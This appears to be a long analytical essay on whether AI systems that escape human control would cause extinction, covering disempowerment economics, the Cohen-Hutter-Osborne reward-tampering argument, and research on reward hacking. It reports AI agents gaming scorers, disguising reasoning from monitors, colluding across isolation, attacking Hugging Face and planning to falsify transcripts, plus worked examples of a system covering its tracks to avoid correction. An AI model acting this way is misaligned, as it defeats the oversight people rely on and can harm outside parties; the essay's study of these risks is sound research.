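Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory argued in a forum post that Christiano's scenarios have less than a 0.1% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe. If an AI-run company used too much oxygen, he said, there would be a public outcry, lawsuits and plenty of time to regulate. He assumed that each AI system would be far too weak to take over alone and would run only a small part of the world, probably less than 1%. He also assumed that the systems would have different goals and enter service years apart, so their failures would happen at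 different times and people could learn from each one.

A commenter replied that this describes only the early part of the story. The commenter argued that species usually die out because a much more powerful species changes their surroundings while pursuing large projects nearby, not because another species deliberately hunts them down. Humans would likewise gradually lose real power while keeping the appearance of it. Once they no longer controlled the media or the government, AI systems would decide how oxygen is used by negotiating with each other, and a human protest would matter only as much as one of those systems cared about it. Another commenter put the chance of extinction in Christiano's scenario at about 90%, and pointed out that humans have nearly wiped out chimpanzees without planning to.

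An estimate of 90% is about a thousand times Barten's, but part of the gap arises because they were imagining different situations. Barten started from a world in which humans still make the rules, so his low figure mostly reflects a belief that they would keep control. The commenters were asking what powerful systems would do once humans had lost control. Their disagreement is therefore at least partly about $P(L)$, and they could still agree about $P(E \mid L)$.

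Barten accepted some of this after the discussion. He said other people seemed to have more powerful AI systems in mind than he did, in jobs such as chief executive or head of state, and that such systems could cause extinction if they all worked together. But he doubted they would. He argued that society would employ an AI journalist as well as an AI chief executive. A factory that was using up the oxygen would be a great story for the journalist, and an AI policymaker would then regulate the factory. This is a better argument than the one about public outcry, because it could work even if humans had little say.

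Barten's argument depends on the AI journalist and the AI policymaker doing their jobs. In Christiano's account, developers train these systems on proxies too, and an AI journalist that maximises readership has no particular reason to report accurately on oxygen. A commenter also expected AI systems to be very good at making deals, so an American advertising system and a Chinese military one might find a trade that benefits both. Differences between the systems' goals would protect humans only if at least one powerful system had human survival as a goal, or had a goal that required it.

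Barten and his critics also drew different lessons from existing technology. One critic said that societies have taken few effective measures against polarisation on social media, and that even an obviously bad use of AI such as deepfakes seems hard to ban. Barten answered that people tolerate social media because they judge it worth having. He pointed out that Dutch secondary schools have banned smartphones during lessons, and thought that a society which can act to improve concentration can surely act to prevent extinction. These examples come from a world where humans write the laws, so they are evidence about whether people would act in time, but little evidence of what would happen afterwards.

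The comparison with animals is also weaker than it appears. A species that lives in one valley or eats one plant is easy to wipe out by accident, whereas rats and crows have benefited from human expansion. Humans are generalists like rats, and they can also heat a house or purify water. To wipe out humans by accident, AI systems would have to change the planet far more than humans have, and leave no refuge.

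### How far industry could heat the planet

Waste heat gives some idea of how large a change growth alone could make. Nearly all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Today's waste heat is therefore less than 0.02% of the absorbed sunlight, far too little to affect the global climate noticeably.

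It would reach 1% at 1,200 TW, or 60 times present use. If energy use grows by a fraction $g$ each year, the number of years this takes is

$$t=\frac{\ln 60}{\ln(1+g)}$$

At 3% growth, the answer is about 140 years. At 30%, it is about 16 years. The world economy has never grown that fast, but it might if machines built more machines without relying on human workers.

A planet that receives more heat warms up until it radiates the extra heat away. The power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, and the Earth as seen from space radiates like a body at about 255 kelvin (−18 °C). If $x$ is the waste heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight, the warming before any knock-on effects is roughly

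$$\Delta T = 255\left[(1+x)^{1/4}-1\right]$$

| Waste heat compared with absorbed sunlight | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth | Warming before knock-on effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 139 | 16 | 0.6 °C |
| 10% | 600 | 216 | 24 | 6 °C |
| 100% | 6,000 | 294 | 33 | 48 °C |

Knock-on effects such as extra water vapour and melting ice would increase the first figure to perhaps 2 °C. Added to the warming from greenhouse gases, this heating would bring worse heatwaves and failed harvests, and it could kill a great many people. It would not by itself kill everyone, since humans already live in places whose average temperatures differ by far more than that. But with the warming at the bottom of the table, nobody could live unprotected anywhere on the surface.

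At 3% growth, about 155 years separate the first row from the last, but at 30% the gap is less than 18 years. An economy growing that fast would therefore move quickly from heating that people could adapt to into heating that they could not. The oceans would delay much of the warming, perhaps by decades, so measured temperatures would also understate the danger.

This is an illustration, and the growth might stop early for several reasons. An economy can grow faster than its energy use. Computers need cooling, so an overheated planet would be a problem for AI systems too, and they might build in space instead. The amount of heating also depends on the energy source. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, while nuclear reactors and power beamed from orbit add new heat. But if the proxy is output and doesn't include the climate, AI systems would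 limit the heating to suit their machines, and that limit could be well above what humans can tolerate.

### An economy that no longer needs people

The Production Web assumes that companies eventually have no reason to look after anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could happen across a whole society without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies and governments now serve people fairly well. People help to keep it that way by voting and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think these systems' need for human work matters even more. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and payments for labour have been about 60% for over a century.

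A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has good reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on automated police would need its citizens less still. History's many murderous regimes all depended on people, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit would disappear once machines did the work.

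In this account, every AI system might do exactly what its owner asked. The bad proxies are profit, economic growth and military strength, which are all older than AI. They have tracked human welfare to some extent because the workers, customers and soldiers were human. In the 100-unit example, this dependence on people is $v$, the points that only living people can supply, and automation reduces it towards zero.

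Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay as rich as they are now, or become much richer, but the share of the economy they control shrinks towards nothing. Almost all activity might serve AI operations that have no value to humans. They regard this as an enormous loss of potential even if nobody's life gets worse, so it is a form of curtailment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI companies outbid them for land and energy, and suppliers stop supplying goods for humans because other customers pay more. Some things, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, might still be very cheap while food or housing became unaffordable.

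"Gradual Disempowerment" makes a cautious claim about extinction. It argues that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes" because it would be global and permanent, and because human flourishing takes substantial resources. Its main argument says only that "even basic self-preservation and sustenance may become unfeasible". The paper gives no probability of extinction, and it counts disempowerment as an existential catastrophe whether or not anyone dies. Its point about resources supports the loss of flourishing better than it supports extinction, since keeping some people alive takes far fewer resources than letting them flourish.

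In a 2024 passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or some combination of them. He places most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. In the passage he describes a rough mechanism, in which automated industries become able to sustain an economy without humans, but he gives no calculation, so the figures are best read as a personal judgement.

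People might not notice or prevent this, because, Kulveit and colleagues argue, each institution they might use to protect themselves is under the same pressures as the others. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone with a basic income. The state gains power over its citizens because they now depend on its payments and it no longer needs their taxes. A country that limits AI to avoid this loses ground to countries that don't. Wages might also be a poor warning sign. In one simplified trajectory that Kulveit and colleagues present, based on earlier economic work, wages rise during the first part of the transition and collapse before automation is complete.

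Later work has mapped this route but added little new evidence for it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents it as a flowchart in which capable AI leads to widespread use, people lose economically viable jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to come late in the chain, by controlling how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. People without jobs can survive if others provide for them, but Kulveit and colleagues would answer that this support depends on the state continuing to have reasons to provide it.

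The 2026 critique *Why do we need social singularity?* examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a related account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until some event triggers its collapse. It argues that gradual accounts like these assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is especially important for extinction, because machines would have to become self-sufficient before the damage to society was bad enough to stop them. An economy whose customers were destitute and whose institutions were failing might stop improving its AI systems before they could manage without human workers, leaving people with some bargaining power.

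### Living on as owners of capital

People can have an income without working. Humans own practically everything today, and if they kept even a small part of it, a fast-growing economy might make them very rich. Kulveit and colleagues accept that capital ownership or redistribution could support people for a time.

One reply to Critch's post argues that owners who spend some of their income on living well would lose their share of wealth only very slowly to AI systems that reinvest almost everything. Suppose the average saver reinvests 99% of income and a human owner reinvests 95%. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction reinvested, she will have lost only about a third of her original share by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. The reply put the loss at about half, which would hardly change the argument. She would still be thousands of times richer than when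 she started, and keeping humans safe and comfortable would cost very little compared with that wealth.

This is reassuring about goods that the economy can make more of. Land is harder to expand, and so are fresh water and any energy supply close to its limit. Suppose that people need a fraction $h$ of some scarce resource to survive, that payments for this resource take up a fraction $r$ of all income, and that humans receive a fraction $s$ of all income. If everyone pays the same price, people can afford to survive only if

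$$s \ge r\,h$$

If people need a tenth of the resource, and it accounts for half of all income, they must receive at least 5% of income. With only 3%, some or all of them would die. The size of the economy doesn't change this threshold, because growth raises the price of the scarce resource along with everyone's income. People could therefore have plenty of films and medicines but be unable to buy enough food. New supply would help. If AI companies found a way to grow food with a hundredth of the land, $h$ would fall and a very small share of income would be enough.

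The figures are also for humanity as a whole, but ownership is very unequal. People without capital would fall below the line first, and the richest families might never fall below it. Rising prices could therefore kill billions of people and still leave survivors who own land.

A more serious doubt is whether humans would keep what they own. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital doesn't preserve power when technology is changing fast. His example is the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats didn't starve, so the example is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for extinction. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who consider the possibility that humans would become too weak to defend their property rights.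 Those rights depend on enforcement by courts and police, and after a permanent loss of control, AI systems would be running both.

Even total poverty would leave some people alive. Barten notes that isolated groups in the Amazon and on remote islands have barely any contact with the rest of the world and don't depend on it for survival. A subsistence farmer can also survive without a job or affordable bread in the city, but not if somebody takes her fields or poisons her well. The economic route can therefore explain why nobody with power would protect the last humans, but it would lead to extinction only in combination with the physical changes that Critch describes.

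### Whether humans are too many and too scattered

In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined how hard it would be to bring about such physical changes. Their lead author, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their hypothesis was that humans are so adaptable, numerous and dispersed that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an attempt to kill everyone could succeed, not whether AI would make one.

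One analysis considered three ways an AI system might try to kill everyone. Nuclear weapons would probably fail. Even if the system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the blasts could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout would not cover all usable farmland. A single disease would probably fail too. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of diseases could perhaps come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.

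The third method was climate change. Warming from carbon dioxide would not be enough, since survivors could move as far as the poles. But industry can make much more powerful greenhouse gases that stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would heat the Earth until no habitable place was left.

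Vermeer writes that "None of our AI-initiated extinction scenarios could happen by accident", and lists four things an AI system would need to cause extinction. These conditions are for a deliberate attempt while humans can still resist. The Production Web reaches its last stage only after humans have lost control, when the conditions look rather different.

| RAND's condition for deliberate extinction | Does extinction as a side effect need it? |
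|---|---|
| The AI has the objective of causing extinction | No |
| It controls the physical systems that create the threat | Yes, though AI systems running all industry would already have this |
| It can persuade humans to help and to hide what it is doing | No, once humans can no longer intervene |
| It can keep going without humans to support it | Yes |

The fourth condition is demanding. If factories still needed human technicians, pollution that killed most of them would shut the factories down, and the survivors would have a chance to recover. The Production Web assumes that factories no longer need technicians. RAND's team thought it plausible that someone could build AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

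Vermeer's claim about accidents is convincing for weapons and disease, because somebody would have to go after the survivors deliberately. It is less convincing for greenhouse gases, which spread everywhere once released, so nobody has to look for survivors. Makers of computer chips and electrical equipment already use gases of this type, although in tiny amounts by comparison. While humans are in charge, a company that released hundreds of millions of tonnes would have to hide it from international monitors. If humans had no power to stop it, an AI economy could release the gases simply because capturing them cost more than it was worth. RAND's study therefore makes accidental extinction look unlikely in today's world, but its climate case also shows that a large industry could produce the quantities involved.

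Barten's organisation criticised the study for asking how an AI could kill everyone at once, when taking control requires far fewer deaths. In May 1940 the Netherlands, with 9 million people, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of them, or roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI system that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, without time pressure and by any means it chose.

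The same reasoning applies if the AI systems aren't trying to kill anyone. Suppose that after a permanent loss of control there is a 1% chance each century that some industrial project destroys the last places where humans can live. The chance that humans survive for 100,000 years is then $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. The risk might well fall over time, for example if the systems moved most of their industry into space, and humans could then last much longer. But the risk would have to fall a long way, and with nobody able to object, this would happen only if the systems' plans happened to leave the Earth habitable or the systems had some reason to keep it habitable.

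## Extinction through resistance to correction

The companies in the Production Web use up what people need without aiming to harm them. Extinction could also come about more directly, if AI systems act against people because people can interfere with the proxy. Operators can replace the proxy or switch off the system that optimises it, and either would usually lower the score on the original proxy. A capable enough system therefore has a reason to stop them, even if its proxy doesn't refer to humans.

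### How a score could become a reason to remove people

Suppose an automated police service earns up to 100 points a day for keeping complaints low. It has been intimidating people into silence, which earns 90 points a day, and its operators may be about to find out. If they make it police honestly, more people will complain, and the original proxy would award only 50 points a day. The system puts the chance of this correction at 20%. It could prevent the correction by covering its tracks, at a cost of 500 points' worth of effort. Over the next $T$ days, covering its tracks pays if

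$$0.2\times(90-50)\times T>500$$

which means if $T$ is more than about 62 days. A system that counts only today's points wouldn't bother, but one that plans ten years ahead would gain about 29,000 points for its 500. It needs no fear of death and no dislike of its operators. This is how a bad proxy could lead to the power-seeking that, according to critics, a permanent lock-in requires.

The calculation assumes that the system keeps pursuing the original proxy after learning that people want to replace that proxy. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes an alternative, in which a robot is unsure what its owner wants and treats her decision to switch it off as information about her preferences. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to her, and she knows which. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average. If the robot lets her decide, she will allow the good action and stop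 the bad one, which is worth 5 on average, so the robot does better by not disabling the switch. This advantage disappears if the robot is certain about its goal, as a system whose only goal was a high score would be.

The police service would score even higher by controlling the measurement. Even intimidation can't prevent every complaint, so the service never quite reaches 100 points. If it controlled the complaints database, it would score 100 every day whatever happened on the streets, and it would also hide the evidence that people need to correct it.

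People could still rebuild the database or cut the power, so the score isn't secure until they can do neither. In the 100-unit example, AI systems kept people alive as long as living people added more than 10 points. If people might also interfere, reducing the expected score by $r$ points, the systems would keep them alive only if they added more than $10+r$. But the systems could also reduce $r$ without killing anyone. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes an agent that secures its dominance by "neutralizing all intelligent threats to it (read: people)", which it could do by locking everyone up securely.

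### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) give the most explicit version of this argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They study an idealised agent that acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns from experience what makes the reward high.

In their example, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses: the reward is the number on the box (the box hypothesis), or it is the number the camera sees (the camera hypothesis). The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4 at the time, the box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, and from then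 on it gets the most reward by keeping the paper in place.

People usually give an agent a reward to signal that something in the world is satisfactory. Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent can always suspect that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and that no observation could refute this. For example, if a supervisor cancels the reward whenever she sees the agent tampering with it, the agent learns that she is also part of the machinery it needs to control.

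The argument has six assumptions, which can be paraphrased as follows:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up hypotheses about how an unfamiliar environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large built-in bias against ideas like the camera hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses against each other at little cost.
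5. If nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent would take control of its reward, and the last two are needed for extinction. The reward is never perfectly safe, because equipment breaks and people might retake the camera, so more energy and defences always help a little. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a plain-language account of the argument, describes the agent using all available energy "to secure a fortress around its camera". According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, people would then have no energy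 left for things like growing food.

This last step requires an agent that cares only about reward. Even if leaving humans alone raised the chance of losing the reward by only one in a billion, such an agent would prefer to remove them. An agent that even slightly preferred that humans live might accept that risk.

### Objections to the six assumptions

Michael Cohen defends the assumptions one by one in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He also gives deliberately optimistic estimates of how likely each is to fail.

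The most heated dispute is about assumption 1. Critics say that reward may simply strengthen whatever behaviour came before it, so a trained system need not think about reward, let alone want it. Humans learn partly through dopamine, but few devote their lives to maximising it. Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without investigating where reward comes from. An agent that has 50 attempts at each of a series of new video games must investigate what raises the score, and would discover that doing the same is useful elsewhere. He thinks people are different because many of their drives are innate.

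A commenter on Cohen's essay objected that an agent could aim for a high score in a game without wanting the score for its own sake, but also expected an agent with almost any goal to want control over the process that updates its goals. If that is right, the prediction that the agent would interfere with its own correction still holds, though its motive would be different.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an experiment that provides some evidence on whether training for a score produces systems that aim to satisfy the scorer. OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model beliefs about what users, developers and the grading algorithm preferred, then tested what it did when human instructions and the grader conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed.

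Assumption 2 fails for agents that developers keep close to human behaviour, because a human would rarely test what happens when someone covers the camera. The KL penalties discussed earlier have roughly this effect. Cohen gives a 40% chance that the assumption fails for at least 40% of very advanced agents, but only a 5% chance that it fails for 90% of them. He expects developers to loosen the penalty once it keeps systems from doing better than humans.

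The objections to assumptions 3 and 4 depend on a trade-off that simple arithmetic can illustrate. Suppose the agent now gets 0.6 a day, would get 1 a day if the camera hypothesis were true, and would lose one day's reward by testing it. If it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of $q$ and plans over $T$ days, the test pays when

$$q\times 0.4\times T>0.6$$

The agent needs to plan more than 150 days ahead if $q$ is 1%, and more than four million years ahead if $q$ is one in a billion. A strong enough bias against the camera hypothesis or a short enough planning horizon would therefore prevent the experiment.

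Cohen agrees that a program trained only on chess would probably have such a bias, because "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler theory than one involving a computer on a planet called Earth. But he expects useful agents to model the real world, and thinks an agent that dismissed reasonable hypotheses without evidence would be bad at other things too. He may underrate what systems learn from human writing, which could make "the user wants working code" a far more natural idea than "the user wants a number in a file".

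Assumption 4 also fails if the agent stops seeing its reward, because it can then never find out which hypothesis is true. Cohen says it would try to satisfy both, guarding the paper in front of the camera and also raising the number on the box, which in the example means making the world good. Such an agent might leave people very well off. But he doubts that many developers would give up continual learning without a special reason.

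Under Assumption 5, something is probably possible if there is no conceivable way to prove that it isn't. The lack of such a proof is weak evidence that an agent could do something as specific as take over the world before anyone notices. Developers could also build a barrier that makes such a proof possible. In one of Cohen's own designs, an agent and its human operator are sealed in a room together for each episode, and the episode ends if anything threatens the seal. The agent is designed to maximise only the reward within the episode, so controlling the outside world wouldn't help it. Cohen thinks this could well work, but that few developers would go to the trouble.

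Finally, one objection to assumption 6 is that the better player can lose if the other side starts with all the factories, weapons and allies. Cohen answers that by a sufficiently advanced agent he means one that could take over the world if it wanted to. This is close to a definition, so the assumption is hard to deny, but it leaves open whether anyone will ever build such an agent.

Cohen estimates at least a 39% chance that AI kills everyone at some point, given that developers deploy AGI by 2070. He adds up the chances of each route to survival as if the routes never overlapped, which can overstate the chance of survival. He assigns 48 percentage points to people stopping the dangerous systems, 3 to the absence of careless developers, and 10 to the assumptions reliably failing. Much of the total rests on political guesses, such as a 20% chance that governments successfully enforce a ban,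 and we can't check those guesses using the mathematics of reward.

### Which systems the argument covers

The argument is about agents that plan over a long period, learn about an unfamiliar world, and keep learning what their goal is from signals such as reward. It does not cover most of today's systems.

| System | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A program that has only seen chess | No | It has a much simpler explanation of its reward |
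| A model that only imitates human writing | No | It has no reward to secure |
| An agent that cares only about its next short task | Probably not | The experiment takes up too much of its horizon |
| A human-level agent with long-term goals | No | It probably couldn't win a conflict with humanity |
| A far more capable agent that plans for years and keeps learning from reward | Yes | All six assumptions could hold |

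Cohen says he doesn't expect merely human-level AI to pose an existential risk, except by helping people build something more advanced. The argument therefore applies to Christiano's world only if competition pushes companies and governments from narrow systems to the kind in the last row, as Kosoy expects.

Some familiar safeguards would not change the conclusion about that last kind of system. Developers might design an agent to be indifferent to being switched off, so that it has no reason to disable its off switch. Cohen points out that the agent could still set up a second program to protect its reward, because a plan that works without the agent is less fragile. Switching off the agent would leave the second program running.

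Monitoring has a similar weakness. If developers never give a reward above 0.9, an agent that predicts a reward of 1 must be planning to tamper, so that prediction would make an excellent alarm. But if they train the agent not to set off the alarm, it can learn to tamper and give itself only 0.9. Something similar already happens with language models that write out their reasoning. Rogero reports that when developers include a monitor of this reasoning in the training signal, models can learn to disguise their reasoning while they continue to cheat.

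### Reward hacking and what it leads to

The best available evidence on the early steps of the argument comes from reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a method the developers didn't intend. METR, which evaluates AI models, found many examples in several companies' models (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). The models exploited bugs in the scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task. They were aware that users wouldn't want this and, when asked, disavowed cheating.

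METR also tested whether instructions would reduce hacking. The hacking rate was 80% with the original prompt and stayed at 80% when the prompt said not to cheat. It fell to 70% when the prompt said not to reward hack, and also when the prompt said that the model's work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease and asked it to take no shortcuts. It rose to 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended. Telling the system what people want, which is the simplest form of correction, therefore made little difference.

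When developers block one way of cheating, models sometimes look for another. In a case Rogero describes, the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the models tried to get around the block with other commands. Similar behaviour occurs outside tests. The research group Transluce examined records of people using coding agents and found agents overstating their success and weakening the processes meant to check them. Nearly 2% of the records contained severe cases. Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more often, but their methods have become more sophisticated.

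In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of models that learned to reward hack, or cheat to earn reward, during reinforcement learning. Learning to do this drastically increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, disruption of monitors and sabotage of safety research. The models began to undermine oversight although nobody had rewarded them for it. The police service in the earlier example resists correction after calculating what it would lose, but Anthropic's result suggests that resistance could also develop as a side effect of learning to cheat.

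Further training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting worked better. In this method, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so it learns to hack as a way of following instructions. Anthropic recommends it as one of several layers of defence, and Rogero says that researchers don't understand well why it works.

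*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the main result in a simple open-source environment, with four or five training runs per condition. Reward hacking increased misalignment, while inoculation prompting and environments that are harder to exploit reduced it. The researchers also trained models on synthetic documents meant to break the link between reward hacking and wider misbehaviour. The models seemed to accept the new belief, but reward hacking still made them more misaligned. The same technique could steer what a model learned when used to teach a new association instead of overriding an old one.

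However, success on such tests may be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide the misbehaviour so that it appears only in certain contexts. Developers who did not test in those contexts would wrongly think that they had corrected the system. Even so, it is encouraging for correction that a change of wording can substantially reduce the problem, and these models did not prevent anyone from retraining them.

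### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of their behaviour. OpenAI invited the investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, to examine about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

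The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can break into a program through one specified weakness. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, many of them after getting an impossible task. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them.

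The agents spent the following days looking for a way to fool or tamper with the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined in, although agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They gained access to private records and code. OpenAI's version of the test apparently did not check the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

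This resembles the second step of the argument, in which controlling the measurement becomes more attractive than doing the task. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful tests of a way to do it. The agents did real damage to an outside company in pursuit of a score.

However, the agents did not behave quite like Cohen's reward maximiser. Some ran experiments that risked or ruined their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. Several of these agents thought they had already spoiled their score and had little to lose, but others worried about giving up a good chance and went ahead under pressure from the group. According to one researcher, training had taught the agents to work together in certain cases, which may partly explain this. Groups of agents might therefore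 protect a score more effectively than a theory of one selfish agent would predict.

OpenAI's first correction didn't last. On 4 July earlier agents' heavy use of an internal system caused an outage, which led OpenAI to investigate. Two days later it replaced the system, which erased the messages agents had left there. By 8 July new agents were communicating again, since the fix had removed one channel but not their motive for communicating. A later, more forceful response worked, at least in stopping the agents' activity against Hugging Face. Many agents stopped at once early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended them, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI has since deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the agents. Some agents that lost their access waited or told the others. OpenAI reports that agents continued to compromise its own systems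 after 13 July, but the investigation did not cover this.

None of this amounts to lasting control. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) does conclude that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without people's knowledge. But starting one is much easier than keeping it going while the developers try to shut it down. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot", which seems fair if the warning is about losing control.

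It is much weaker evidence about extinction. When agents explained why they wanted to falsify transcripts, they were always trying to fool the automated scorer, not humans, and the investigators report no step towards killing anyone. This is consistent with Christiano's view that developers could train early systems to avoid killing people. But Cohen's argument also predicts this behaviour from agents that are too weak to defeat humanity and can pass a test without doing so. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They also relied heavily on one of the models involved in the attack to analyse the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

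## Whether AI systems in control would keep humans alive

If AI systems far more capable than the agents that broke into Hugging Face took permanent control, humans could no longer stop them, and people would survive only if the systems had some reason to leave them alive. Survival would then depend on how much the systems would give up by sparing people, and on whether their goals included anything that outweighed that loss.

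People who agree that an AI takeover would be a disaster disagree widely about whether humans would survive it. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told the Clearer Thinking podcast that superhuman AI would kill everyone if people built it soon with anything like modern methods. In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%.

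### What it would cost to spare people

Christiano thinks that sparing people would mainly delay AI systems' expansion. An industry that grew as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat, so AI systems that wanted people to survive on Earth would have to grow a little more slowly. During the delay, some distant galaxies would pass out of reach as the universe expanded. He guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and that an AI could gain roughly a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing humans.

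Ryan Greenblatt gives similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks preserving the Earth would probably use less than a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach. Keeping people in shelters while industry boiled the oceans would use even less, and scanning their brains and running them as digital minds might use only a trillionth.

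A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people would spend far more than that on many goals, such as preserving the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He argues that when the resources at stake are this small, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources.

However, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that an AI wouldn't have a reason to spare people merely because doing so would take few resources. He supposes that AI systems surround the Sun with a shell that collects its energy. If they left a hole to let sunlight reach the Earth, they would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault doesn't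 send people $77 merely because he can afford to. He might spend it on something, but only if he wanted what he was buying.

Soares argues similarly that an AI completely indifferent to people could take the energy in living things as well as the energy in the Sun. It would also have a reason to remove humans, who might build a rival superintelligence, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them. Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make humans almost harmless using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter said that several superintelligent guards for each person would take few resources compared with feeding that person. The threat from humans therefore seems a strong motive for killing them only if the AI is still fairly weak.

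Yudkowsky also has to explain why any AI would want all the sunlight instead of a little. He says that a company whose AI settled for a little would consider it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training AI to solve hard problems teaches it to be tenacious. In 2024, OpenAI asked its o1 model to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model found another fault, used it to start a new copy of the program, and made that copy reveal the answer. The attack on Hugging Face is more recent evidence of the same tendency. But tenacity doesn't determine what an AI's goal includes, and an AI whose goal gave some weight to living people could be just as tenacious in protecting them.

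Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky claims that these arguments settle the matter. Soares says his post covers only an indifferent AI, and Yudkowsky says he is refuting only the idea that the size of the solar system makes people safe. Greenblatt agrees with them that AI systems with all the power and no motive to keep humans alive would let everyone die. The disagreement is over how likely AI systems are to have even a slight motive to do so. Soares thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano thinks preferences form in messy ways, and he can see the chance of slight concern being as low as 50%, but not 10%.

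### Sparing people in a growing economy

How strong the concern has to be depends partly on the shape of the proxy. In the 100-unit example, people needed 10 units to survive. Suppose that the economy grows to $Y$ units while their needs stay the same. The AI systems might value output linearly, so that every extra unit counts equally, or logarithmically, so that every doubling counts equally. If value is logarithmic, giving up 10 units costs

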